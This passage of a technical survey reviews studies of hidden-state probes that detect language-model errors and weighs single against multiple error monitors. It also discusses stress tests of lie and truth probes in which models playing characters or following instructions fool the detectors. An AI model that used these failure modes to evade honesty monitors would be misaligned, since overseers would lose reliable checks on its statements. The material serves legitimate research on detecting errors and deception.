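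Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much a model's familiarity with the subject contributes to the signal. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses [A], [B] and [C]", and trained probes to predict from this whether the model would answer the original question correctly. The probes kept 54–75% of the original probes' lead over guessing on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH, where a word like "eigenvalue" reveals the topic. On GSM1K they scored 0.49. A probe that has mostly learned which subjects a model is familiar with would have no useful information there, which may be one reason trivia probes failed on word problems when given only the question.

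### Predicting accuracy or consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their own accuracy. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without writing any working. Before each answer, a linear probe on the retrained model predicted the probability that the original model would give to the right option. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

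The researchers compared the predictions with this probability, which they call accuracy, and with the model's consistency:

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M, where H(p) = −Σ p log p

Here p is the set of probabilities the model gives to the options and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

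Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. But on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably picked a wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

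The difference seems to depend on how close the test questions are to the training data. The arithmetic test questions fell between the training categories in difficulty, while the other tests covered topics quite separate from the training data, such as ophthalmology. When Yax and colleagues applied the models trained on arithmetic to science and medicine, the models' predictions followed consistency instead of accuracy. Models trained on science or medicine followed consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic. Consistency also emerged earlier in training and was still readable from the middle of the network, where most of the accuracy signal disappeared.

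Their explanation is that a model can learn from its training record which sorts of questions it gets right, as an outside observer could, but this knowledge applies only to similar questions. The model can also use how strongly it favours one answer, which is available for any question. If so, the signal that carries over from one kind of error to another may mostly reflect how consistently the model answers. This would also explain why probes trained on trivia work on simple sums, though nobody has tested that directly.

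This evidence is limited because accuracy and consistency overlap heavily in a model that is usually right, and outside arithmetic the two correlations differed by only about 0.12 on average. The models had also been retrained for the task, unlike those in ordinary probing studies. Consistency also can't be all that probes detect, since Tan and colleagues' probes did much better than guessing even on errors that the model repeated in every sample. However, those probes were trained and tested on the same sort of question, and Yax and colleagues would also expect probes to detect more than consistency in that case.

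### How much hidden states add to the output

If probes mostly register confidence, they should add little to a detector that already uses the model's output probabilities. In *Detection Without Correction*, simple confidence did better than the probes. For the five models with at least 410 million weights, AUROCs on trivia were 0.71–0.76 for confidence and 0.66–0.73 for the best probes. But the confidence score used the whole answer, while the probes read no further than its first few tokens. Orgad and colleagues, whose probes read the exact answer, found that probes did better than confidence.

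Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a much stronger detector from the output and then measured what hidden states added to it. It combined the wording of the question and answer, surface features such as length, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated samples. In one task, models had to produce the catalogue identifier of a cyberattack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. The other task consisted of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. These are the AUROCs, with the final column calculated from them:

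| Model and task | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain | Gain as a share of the distance to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |

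Li and colleagues conclude that a probe can do well alone and still add little to an output detector. This is right for the identifiers, but the gains there are tiny partly because the output detector already scores almost perfectly. Adding hidden states closed about the same share of the remaining gap to a perfect score on both tasks. Hidden states therefore seem to contain some information that the output features miss, although most of what they contain overlaps with those features.

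The identifier task is also an extreme example of how a surface feature can predict the label. With Qwen, a classifier given only the identifier scored 0.98. The same identifiers could appear in training and test data, so the classifier could learn which ones were real without any information about the model. A probe on hidden states could use the same shortcut.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) explains how probes can outperform a model's own verdicts without revealing hidden knowledge. It compared probes on GPT2-XL and GPT-J with the models' answers to direct questions. On science questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%. But the probe was seldom confidently right where the model was confidently wrong. Its advantage came mostly from uncertain cases, in which its probabilities were more realistic. Averaging the two raised accuracy to 90.5%,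 so each had some information the other lacked. Confident contradictions were more common on one of the three datasets, a collection of true and false claims.

### Truth probes when a model plays a role

A probe can also respond to whether an answer fits the prompt. Researchers can test this by having a model play someone with false beliefs, so that the answer that fits the prompt is false.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then applied truth and lie probes from earlier work. In one test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by telling the prompts apart. In a stricter test, both answers followed the character's prompt.

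They also built datasets that set truth against other properties. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more probable. In the compliance test, the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, and the right answer broke this rule: to "What is 7+6?", the options were "(13)" and "[11]". These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Each answer with its own prompt | Both with the character's prompt | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
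|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| The new probe: statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

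In the compliance test, nearly all the earlier probes ranked the wrong answer above the right one. If these probes track compliance, they might detect many context-unfaithful errors, because departing from a document usually breaks the instruction to use it. They would miss a recall error that the model made while trying to do what the user asked.

The probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt comes closest to a detector of context-unfaithful errors. It still scored 0.90 on false claims about the world when the true and false answers both came after the character's prompt. Only the false answer complied with that prompt, so the probe can't be tracking compliance alone.

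The new probe did well partly because its training data also separated truth from compliance and likelihood. Better data can therefore remove known confusions, but others may remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for confusions, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The study also left out every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so it tested falsehoods that contradict the model's usual answers rather than honest mistakes.

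A second study suggests that truth probes don't simply track what a model is inclined to say. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and gave it false claims that people of the period believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light. They scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Training the model to speak in character raised the score of these false claims by only 0.05, although the model readily voiced the character's views after training.

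The scores changed more when Sturgeon and colleagues trained models on narrow sets of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, which makes models behave badly in general. Scores for claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed those responsible rose by 0.28. A probe's output can therefore change even when the facts and the statement stay the same. The claims in this study came from the user's side of the conversation, though, so the results may not apply to a model's own answers. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports that directions for traits such as assertiveness also change with the character a model is playing, and that this affects how well probes work.

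### Detecting errors without correcting them

If a probe's direction represents correctness and the model uses it, pushing hidden states along that direction should turn some wrong answers into right ones. *Detection Without Correction* tested this on 500 trivia questions with seven models of 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers computed the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers, then added multiples of it to the hidden state at the last position before the answer, in the layer where the probe worked best. They tried six strengths, up to three standard deviations in either direction, and none corrected any errors in any model.

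The researchers suggest that the direction may accompany errors without affecting them, or that steering at one layer and one position may be too weak. Steering corrected no errors even when the models chose tokens with some randomness, which alone would normally turn a few wrong answers into right ones. This makes the test itself look doubtful. The study reports only the share of errors corrected, so it is unclear whether steering changed the answers at all.

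Other studies do report that steering has effects. This study and Sturgeon and colleagues both describe Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method that shifts hidden states towards a truth direction, as making models more truthful. Cho and colleagues' steering changed the error rate on TruthfulQA by several percentage points, while Ying and colleagues' had only slight effects. Steering has much larger effects on other choices, such as whether a model declines to answer or whether it follows a document or its memory.

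These results may fit together if steering can only shift a model between answers it has already stored. On TruthfulQA, a model may have stored both the misconception and the truth. On ordinary trivia, steering along a correctness direction cannot supply the year Estonia adopted the euro (2011) if the model never learned it. Steering should then help with errors a model makes despite knowing the answer, but not with errors from ignorance. The seven models got 36–90% of the trivia questions wrong, so ignorance was probably common. Their failure to improve is therefore weak evidence that the probes missed correctness, though it does count against using such a direction to repair recall errors.

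### Evidence that probes register whether an answer fits

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the view that models register their own errors. The researchers trained probes on answers to four sets of factual questions, using 12 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They then stopped attention from carrying information out of the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and checked whether the probe's classification of the answer changed.

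If the verdict changed, they called the case question-anchored, because the probe relied on the link from question to answer. If the verdict stayed the same, they called the case answer-anchored. They also gave the model the answer without the question. The probe's estimates stayed almost the same in answer-anchored cases and changed a lot in question-anchored ones.

They also kept correct answers but replaced the subject of each question with one from another question, which would normally make the answer wrong. This flipped the probe's prediction far more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones, and more often than replacing random words did. Difficulty and familiarity don't easily explain this, because the new subject need not be harder or more obscure than the old one. In question-anchored cases, the probe seems to detect whether the answer fits the question.

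Some of the contrast follows from how Luo and colleagues sorted the cases. They chose one group because blocking the question changes the verdict, so that group will also be sensitive to other changes to the question. But a measure of how much the question influenced the probe had two separate peaks even before sorting, which is evidence that the division is real.

Question-anchored cases involved better-known subjects and more correct answers. But associated hallucinations also occur with well-known subjects, and they look much like correct recall. The link from question to answer may therefore indicate that the model used a stored association, but not whether that association is the right one.

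The answer-anchored signal was more common for obscure subjects. It could come from surface features, since a probe that doesn't use the question can learn that some answers look invented or are usually wrong. Fake identifiers, for example, could be detected almost perfectly from the identifier alone.

The division helped with detection. A classifier using ordinary hidden states could distinguish the two sorts of case, with an AUROC of 0.75–0.93 across three models. In Llama-3-8B, a single probe scored 0.70–0.89 on the four datasets, versus 0.57–0.85 for a confidence score based on the least certain token. Using a separate probe for each pathway raised the range to 0.75–0.92, and adjusting the attention between question and answer raised it to 0.79–0.94. So even among recall errors, a single probe misses part of the available signal.

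The evidence for a signal of correctness is clearer in arithmetic, although Ashuach and colleagues found no privileged knowledge there before the model answered. In short additions, hidden states can contain the right digit even when the model is about to write a wrong one. Neither the difficulty of the sum nor the model's hesitation would identify that digit. A model can compute a sum from the numbers in the prompt, but if a fact is missing from its weights, a probe has no right answer to find in the hidden states.

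## Can the kind of error itself be read from hidden states?

Probes on hidden states can sort wrong answers in several ways, for instance by whether the model would give the same wrong answer again. But no published study appears to have trained a probe to sort a model's own mistakes into recall errors, reasoning errors and departures from a given text. A high score from such a probe would be easy to misread, because the probe could detect which task the model is doing, and the task usually predicts the kind of error.

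### Error types based on repeated answers

Orgad and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on error types, using only trivia questions from TriviaQA. They had each model answer every question 30 times with some randomness and sorted the questions into types by the pattern of answers. They trained a probe for each type to tell it apart from the others, using hidden states from the model's default answer.

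| Type | Pattern in the 30 answers | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | Declines at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | The right answer and a wrong one at least five times each, with counts at most five apart | 0.61–0.68 |
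| Many answers | More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

These types describe how consistently a model answers, not what kind of error it makes. Suppose a model says in 20 of 30 attempts that Estonia adopted the euro in 2009, which is a recall error, and wrongly adds up Parna Optics' revenue to 92 million in 20 of 30 attempts, which is a reasoning error. Both would be classified as "consistently incorrect".

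The three high scores have fairly simple explanations. A refusal is visible in the words of the answer. The "consistently correct" type includes questions that the model always gets right, so a probe for it is close to an ordinary error detector. A model that gives more than ten different answers is mostly guessing, which low confidence would reveal.

The probes did much worse on the two types where the model has a definite wrong answer. If the scores form bell curves, an AUROC of 0.59–0.68 means that the averages are only about a third to two thirds of a standard deviation apart. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors based on a learned association look much like correct recall.

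Knowing the type could still be useful. When Orgad and colleagues used an error probe to pick the best of the 30 answers, accuracy hardly changed on questions the model mostly got right, but it rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases where the model was mostly wrong or split between two answers.

The classifier that Simhi and colleagues trained to separate ignorance from error despite knowledge also stays within recall. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, did something similar within mathematics. They took failed solutions by Qwen3 models, restarted the model from many points along each one, and counted how often it reached the right answer. This gave three types of failure:

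- Capability gap: the model almost never succeeds, even from the start of the problem.
- Point of no return: success is possible at first, but after a certain step it almost never happens.
- Near miss: the right answer stays within reach throughout.

A classifier that read the model's internal activations separated the first two types better than the best method that didn't use them. It improved AUROC by 0.055 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.049 for the 4-billion-parameter one. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to require a gain of at least 0.05, so only the larger model passed. Both gains were small, and the uncertainty around each includes 0.05, so the difference between the models means little.

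They also found that the way a probe is trained can change the order in which it ranks types of error, so its score may not reliably show which type occurred. They trained two correctness probes in different ways on the same hidden states of the larger model. One scored a point-of-no-return failure as more likely to be correct than a near miss 76% of the time, and the other did so 40% of the time.

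### The nearest evidence on the three kinds

The closest thing to a three-way classifier is probably *HIVE* (2026), a detector for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token. Its verifier gives each answer a verdict and a type label, such as "factual_error", "reasoning_error" or "unsupported". The "unsupported" label covers answers that can't be checked because the reference answers are missing or insufficient, which is different from a context-unfaithful error. *HIVE* treats the accuracy of these labels only as an extra diagnostic, not as evidence about what happens inside the model.

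*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates sources of hallucination by the model's behaviour. Its benchmark has 9,448 items in four groups, which test for wrongly stored knowledge, missing knowledge, reasoning errors and failures to follow instructions. The "probing" in the paper's full title refers to test questions, not to classifiers on hidden states. The paper classifies each error by the item's group and does not diagnose individual wrong answers.

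The groups also don't match the three kinds of error. Summarising, simplifying and extracting information from dialogue make up 37% of the reasoning items, but a model can fail at any of these by departing from the text. Wu and colleagues compare attention maps for the two knowledge groups. Their example of wrongly stored knowledge is a context-unfaithful error, because the prompt contains the right fact and the model answers from memory instead.

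*PRISM* shows that error rates can move in opposite directions. Training Llama-3.1-8B on worked mathematics solutions lowered its error rate on mathematics from 95% to 89%, but raised it from 43% to 67% on wrongly stored knowledge and from 35% to 62% on instructions. This is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because narrow training can damage other abilities whether or not the errors share a mechanism.

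*From Architecture to Output* (2026) offers somewhat better evidence. It compared five pairs of Pythia and Mamba models, matched for size and training data. The Mamba models, which have no attention, failed at free recall as often as the Pythia models but adopted misleading information from the prompt less often. So attention affects how often models adopt misleading information, but not how often they fail at recall. However, an answer that repeats a misleading text is faithful to it, so this result doesn't cover errors that depart from a given text.

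Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, compared how easily they could correct errors on factual and mathematical questions. They paired five "teacher" models with four smaller "students" and fitted a linear map W from the teacher's hidden states to the student's. On questions that only the teacher got right, they changed the student's hidden state during its answer:

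new h = (1 − α)h + αWh(teacher)

α sets the strength of the change. The change corrected 14–50% of the student's errors on TruthfulQA and 9–43% on GSM8K, depending on the pair. The ranking of students reversed between the two benchmarks. Phi-3-Mini's highest correction rate fell from 50% on TruthfulQA to 24% on GSM8K, while Llama-3.2-1B's rose from 17% to 41%. The mathematical answers were more fragile, with no corrections on GSM8K once α reached 0.8.

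These figures are the best of 128 combinations of layer and strength for each pair, so chance may have contributed to the reversal. Armstrong and colleagues also found that a map fitted to TruthfulQA failed on GSM8K, where its R² fell from 0.34 to −3.83. An R² of 0 is no better than always predicting the average. They conclude that the two domains occupy perpendicular parts of the hidden space. But the map includes a constant fitted to the first dataset, so a shift in the average hidden state between datasets could produce the same failure. The comparison is also between tasks, so it doesn't show that the model represents the error in a wrong answer to a factual question differently from the error in a wrong answer to a sum.

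### Recognising the task instead of the error

Several studies confirm that hidden states distinguish recall tasks from reasoning tasks. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate exam questions by how much reasoning they need. It also labelled whole datasets, with GSM8K as reasoning and PopQA as memory. These labels depend only on the question, so they are the same for right and wrong answers. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate the two kinds of question and examines whether it stays the same after further training.

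Recall and reasoning may also use different parts of the model. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) tested 30 factual queries and 30 linguistic puzzles. Disabling the parts associated with recall sharply reduced factual accuracy but left reasoning intact. Disabling those associated with reasoning had the opposite effect.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to distinguish recall errors in trivia answers, reasoning errors in word problems and context-unfaithful errors in summaries. The probe could do this perfectly at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. No error exists at that point, so the probe must be recognising the task.

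The earlier questions about Estonia and Parna Optics illustrate this if we imagine a hidden state with just three numbers. The first is 1 if the question is about the report, the second is 1 if it needs a sum, and the third is 1 if the answer is wrong.

| Question | Hidden state, right answer | Hidden state, wrong answer | Label from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did Estonia adopt the euro? | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | Recall error |
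| What was revenue for the whole year? | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | Reasoning error |
| How many employees did the company have? | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | Context-unfaithful error |

A probe that uses only the first two numbers identifies the kind of every error correctly. But it also labels the correct answer 2011 a recall error and the correct answer 102 million a reasoning error.

Adding "correct" as a fourth label doesn't solve the problem. A classifier could get all four labels right by using the first two numbers to identify the task and the third to tell right answers from wrong ones, even if the third number is the same for every error.

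Testing on more data of the same sort can't expose this problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar one with truth probes. If the true answer always matches the answer the prompt prescribes in the training data, a probe can't separate the two, and it will still pass tests on similar data. Researchers need test cases in which the two differ. For probes of error type, that means cases in which the task is the same but the answer is right.

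### A matched three-way design

To separate the error from the task, researchers could ask the same question in three conditions and collect both right and wrong answers in each:

| Condition | Text before the question "In what year did Estonia adopt the euro?" | Kind of error if the answer is 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | An unrelated text of similar length | Recall error |
| Document | A text stating that Estonia adopted the euro in 2011 | Context-unfaithful error |
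| Calculation | A text stating that Estonia joined the EU in 2004 and adopted the euro seven years later | Reasoning error |

The question, the right answer and the wrong answer are the same in all three conditions, so a probe on the hidden state at the answer can't tell the conditions apart by the answer's wording. This matters because some errors can be identified from their text alone. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) uses separate text encoders with no access to the model that wrote the answer. The encoders detect answers that stay closer to the question than to the supplied document, with an average AUROC of about 0.81. Marín expects the encoders to fail when a wrong answer closely resembles the right one, such as Sydney for Canberra.

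The text before the question still differs, and its length could matter. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests. It corrected for this by subtracting the part of each number in the hidden state that length predicts linearly. The same correction would work here, although it would not remove any nonlinear effect of length.

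Getting enough errors of each kind would be harder. A capable model will rarely misread a date in a short text or get 2004 + 7 wrong, so researchers would have to lengthen the texts and make the calculations harder until error rates were similar across conditions. They would also need to check the model's working, because a wrong answer in the calculation condition is context-unfaithful if the model misread 2004.

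The model might also ignore the text and answer from memory. Researchers could detect this by changing the dates in the text, but the right answers would then differ between conditions. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) used such prompts, in which the text contradicts a stored fact, and labelled each case by whether the answer followed the text or the model's memory. The prompts have the same form under both labels, so a probe can't infer the label from the form of the task.

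Asking about a fact separately can also help identify the kind of error. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models biographies that fitted two scientists except for one decisive fact. The models often chose the wrong scientist even when they correctly answered a separate question about that fact, so missing knowledge can't explain those errors.

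Once the data exist, the test is whether a probe can identify the condition better among wrong answers than among right ones. Write t for the average hidden state of right answers in a condition, and t + e for that of wrong answers. The differences between the memory and calculation conditions are then:

among right answers: t(memory) − t(calculation)

among wrong answers: t(memory) − t(calculation) + e(memory) − e(calculation)

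If all errors have the same mark, the e terms cancel and the two differences are equal. For example, if the conditions are one standard deviation apart among right answers, the AUROC there is 0.76. Among wrong answers, the AUROC is also 0.76 if the errors share a mark, but rises to 0.84 if their marks differ by one standard deviation in a perpendicular direction.

A probe may recognise the condition almost perfectly among right answers, which leaves no room for improvement. Researchers could then remove the average difference between tasks by subtracting from every hidden state the average for right answers in the same condition. In the example, a probe would then identify the kind of error with an AUROC of 0.50 if the marks are the same and 0.76 if they differ. The probe should also beat a classifier that sees only the text. In the experiments of Subhnil and colleagues, such a classifier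 predicted whether an answer was right almost as well as the probe did (0.77–0.78 against 0.81).

In a similar comparison, probes that Jeong and colleagues trained to recognise operations in a chain of thought did slightly worse on faulty steps than on sound ones. If each kind of error had a strong mark of its own, one might expect them to do better on faulty steps. But both scores were close to the maximum, and the probes were not trained to recognise errors, so they could have missed such a mark.

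## Should one build one error monitor or several?

Three specialised monitors, one each for recall errors, reasoning errors and departures from a given text, usually catch somewhat more of these errors than one general monitor does. But together they also raise more false alarms, and much of their advantage can disappear when both designs are set to raise the same number. A general monitor may also be better at detecting errors that nobody thought to label. For some errors, checking the answer directly works better than either design.

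### Four designs

| Design | Labelled data it needs | Running cost | What happens with an error type nobody labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe trained on one kind of error | Right and wrong answers of one kind, such as trivia | One probe | The probe may catch it, miss it or rank it backwards |
| A pooled probe | Examples of every known kind, ideally from many datasets | One probe | The probe catches it only if it shares a signal with the training errors |
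| Separate probes with combined alarms | Enough examples of each kind to train a probe and set its threshold | Three probes, plus the work of handling their false alarms | Any of the three may catch it by luck or through a shared signal |
| A router that picks a probe by task | The same, plus examples of each task | The router and one probe | Only one probe examines it, and it may be the wrong one |

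Computing time is hardly a reason to prefer one probe over several. Rathmayr and colleagues report that their probe takes less than half a millisecond, while the observer model needs 60–198 milliseconds to read the text. Several probes can share one reading, as in the toolkit by Parchiev and colleagues. If the probes use the hidden states of the model that writes the answer, no extra reading is needed.

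Labels cost more, and labels for one kind of error are a poor substitute for labels for another. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on up to 428,619 answers to questions asked without a document. A program had labelled these answers by their overlap with the right answer. On the document-based responses in RAGTruth, these probes had AUROCs of 0.64–0.72, compared with 0.88–0.89 for probes trained on about 15,000 labelled RAGTruth responses. The two sets of probes also differed in layer, numerical precision and number of dimensions. Using all dimensions for both narrows the gap to 0.08–0.21, which is still large for some observer models.

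### False alarms in 10,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, with 200 errors of each kind and 9,400 correct answers. Each of three probes catches 80% of its own kind of error and flags 5% of all other answers. The system raises an alarm if any probe flags an answer.

If the false alarms are independent, all three probes pass a right answer with probability 0.95³, or 0.857. The system therefore flags 14.3% of right answers, which is 1,341 false alarms. It misses an error if the probe for its type misses it and neither of the others flags it, which has probability 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.18. The system catches 492 of the 600 errors, so about 27% of its alarms are real.

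A general monitor that catches 60% of all errors and flags 5% of right answers would find only 360 errors. But it would raise just 470 false alarms, so about 43% of its alarms would be correct.

This comparison depends heavily on the thresholds. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5%, each of the three probes may flag only a share x of right answers, where

1 − (1 − x)³ = 0.05, so x ≈ 1.7%.

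A stricter threshold also misses more errors. If each probe's scores for right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width, a probe that catches 80% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate catches about 64% at a 1.7% rate. The table's estimate of what the general monitor would catch with a looser threshold relies on the same assumption.

| Design | Errors caught (of 600) | False alarms (of 9,400) | Share of alarms that are real |
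|---|---|---|---|
| Three probes, each at 5% | 492 | 1,341 | 27% |
| General monitor at 14.3% | 478 | 1,341 | 26% |
| Three probes, each at 1.7% | 393 | 470 | 46% |
| General monitor at 5% | 360 | 470 | 43% |
| Perfect router, each probe at 5% | 480 | 470 | 51% |
| Router that picks the right probe for 80% of errors | 390 | 470 | 45% |

With equal numbers of false alarms, the three specialised probes catch 82% of errors against the general monitor's 80%, or 65% against 60%. The gain is small given that each specialised probe here is a much better detector, with an AUROC of 0.96 against the general monitor's 0.91.

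Routing keeps false alarms from adding up because only one probe examines each answer. But the router has to pick the right probe for about 73% of errors to match the general monitor, and knowing the task may not be enough to reach that rate. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, 21–29% of wrong answers to mathematics problems came from a conflict with the context. A router that sent all mathematics problems to the reasoning probe would therefore pick the right probe for at most 71–79% of those wrong answers.

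The independence of the false alarms is also an assumption. If all three probes flagged the same right answers, the combined rate would stay at 5%, and if no two flagged the same answer, it would be 15%. Parchiev and colleagues report on two probes in SimpleMem, a system that gives a model a long-term memory. One checks whether the retrieved memories are sufficient to answer the question, and the other whether they support the answer. Their figures imply that the probes withheld 12% and 8% of right answers separately and 18% together, close to the 19% expected if the false alarms were independent.

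The two probes together withheld 59% of wrong answers, compared with 37% and 40% separately. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose from 62% to 77%, but the system withheld a third of all answers. These probes check different things at different times. Three probes on the same hidden state might flag more of the same errors, especially if they all respond to difficulty.

How much worse a general monitor performs than several specialised ones depends on whether the errors share a signal. In the earlier example, where each kind of error shifts the hidden state in a direction perpendicular to the others, a single probe for all three kinds catches 31% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Three specialised probes with a combined false-alarm rate of 5% catch 47%. If all three kinds caused the same shift, the single probe would catch 64%, and separate probes would add nothing.

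The numbers in the example are optimistic for both designs. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a probe with an AUROC of 0.85, a good score in much of this literature, would catch about 43% of errors. A probe with an AUROC of 0.69, which Cheang and colleagues measured on associated hallucinations, would catch about 17%. The alarms are also less useful when errors are rarer. With 60 errors in 10,000 answers instead of 600, only 3% of the three probes' alarms and 7% of the general monitor's would be real.

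### The case for several monitors

Direct comparisons mostly favour specialised detectors, though by small margins. Singh and colleagues trained one detector on five datasets and another on RAGTruth alone. On RAGTruth, the specialised detector did better in 35 of 36 comparisons and tied in one. With Gemma-2-9B as the observer, its AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.816 for the general detector. However, both detectors always receive a source document, so this is specialisation by dataset within one broad kind of error.

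When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, it did slightly worse on each dataset than a probe trained on that dataset alone. Adding the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data, and more elaborate mixtures did no better.

The paper presents this as further evidence that the directions are nearly perpendicular, because overlapping directions would interfere with one another when added. But directions that point partly the same way would reinforce one another, so the result doesn't rule out a common signal.

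The margin is much larger when a general detector has no training data from the target task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that no detector it tested did better than guessing on unfamiliar data, and recommends restricting detectors to narrower kinds of hallucination. Newer detectors do better, as Rathmayr and colleagues' transfer from RAGTruth to HaluEval showed. Even so, builders who can label examples from the target task should benefit from it.

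A single monitor with separate thresholds may provide some of the benefit of building several. Singh and colleagues' detector scored answers in RAGTruth and HaluEval so differently that, at some cut-off, the share of answers scoring below it differed by more than 45 percentage points between the two datasets. They therefore converted scores into probabilities separately for different types of input.

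Rathmayr and colleagues had a similar problem with generators that make few errors. With a cut-off of 0.5, their best probe had an F1 of 0.76 on all responses but about 0.40 on responses from two generators with error rates near 10%. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because F1 falls when errors are rare even if the probe ranks responses equally well. A single pooled probe with a separate threshold for each task would avoid some of these problems.

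A stronger argument for several monitors is that different errors need different remedies. Goel and colleagues tested what to do when a probe detects a wrong earlier answer in a series of arithmetic questions. Having the model redo that answer improved results by 37.5 percentage points when the error was a wrong unit, but worsened them by 18.2 points when it was a wrong percentage base. These figures come from only 9–16 examples per error type.

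Another remedy was to generate several continuations and keep the one the probe scored as least likely to contain an error. In Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four answers and made no correct answer wrong. Goel and colleagues recommend choosing the remedy by error type, but they have no classifier that identifies the type. A monitor for reasoning errors could help with this choice, but only if it does not also flag the other kinds.

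### Averaging and routing

Rathmayr and colleagues compared averaging with one form of routing. They combined their probe with LettuceDetect, a text classifier that marks passages a document doesn't support. These are the results on RAGTruth with the largest observer:

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| Weighted average of the two scores | 0.924 | 0.820 |

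The weight was chosen on the test data. This hardly affected AUROC, which was also 0.924 with equal weights, but F1 fell to 0.804.

The routing scheme kept the text classifier's score when the classifier was confident and otherwise replaced it with the probe's score. Compared with LettuceDetect alone, routing raised AUROC by 0.019–0.029 but lowered F1 at the best cut-off by 0.026–0.042. The researchers attribute the drop in F1 to a mismatch between the two sets of scores. Cases settled by the text classifier had scores near zero, while the probe's scores were spread across the middle of the range, so no single cut-off suited both.

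This result is only weak evidence against a router that picks a probe by task, because the scheme routed cases by confidence and both detectors targeted the same kind of error. The comparison also isn't exact, since routing used some text features that averaging did not. The mismatch might disappear if each route had its own cut-off or if the scores were first converted into comparable probabilities.

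Averaging works less well when the detectors respond to different errors. If only the arithmetic probe responds to a wrong sum, averaging in two uninformative scores dilutes its score. In the example with perpendicular signals, averaging three equally scaled probe scores would reproduce the pooled probe exactly, and that probe catches 31% of errors.

Detectors that use different sources of information may be better candidates for combination. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, compared several types on Llama-3.1-8B. Their own method removes the keyword that most affects the answer and measures how the model's preference between two candidate answers changes. ScientistQA is the set of questions about pairs of similar scientists from Hu and colleagues, and DROP asks questions about a passage, often with some arithmetic. These are the AUROCs:

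| Detector | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing keywords | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Best of three hidden-state detectors | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
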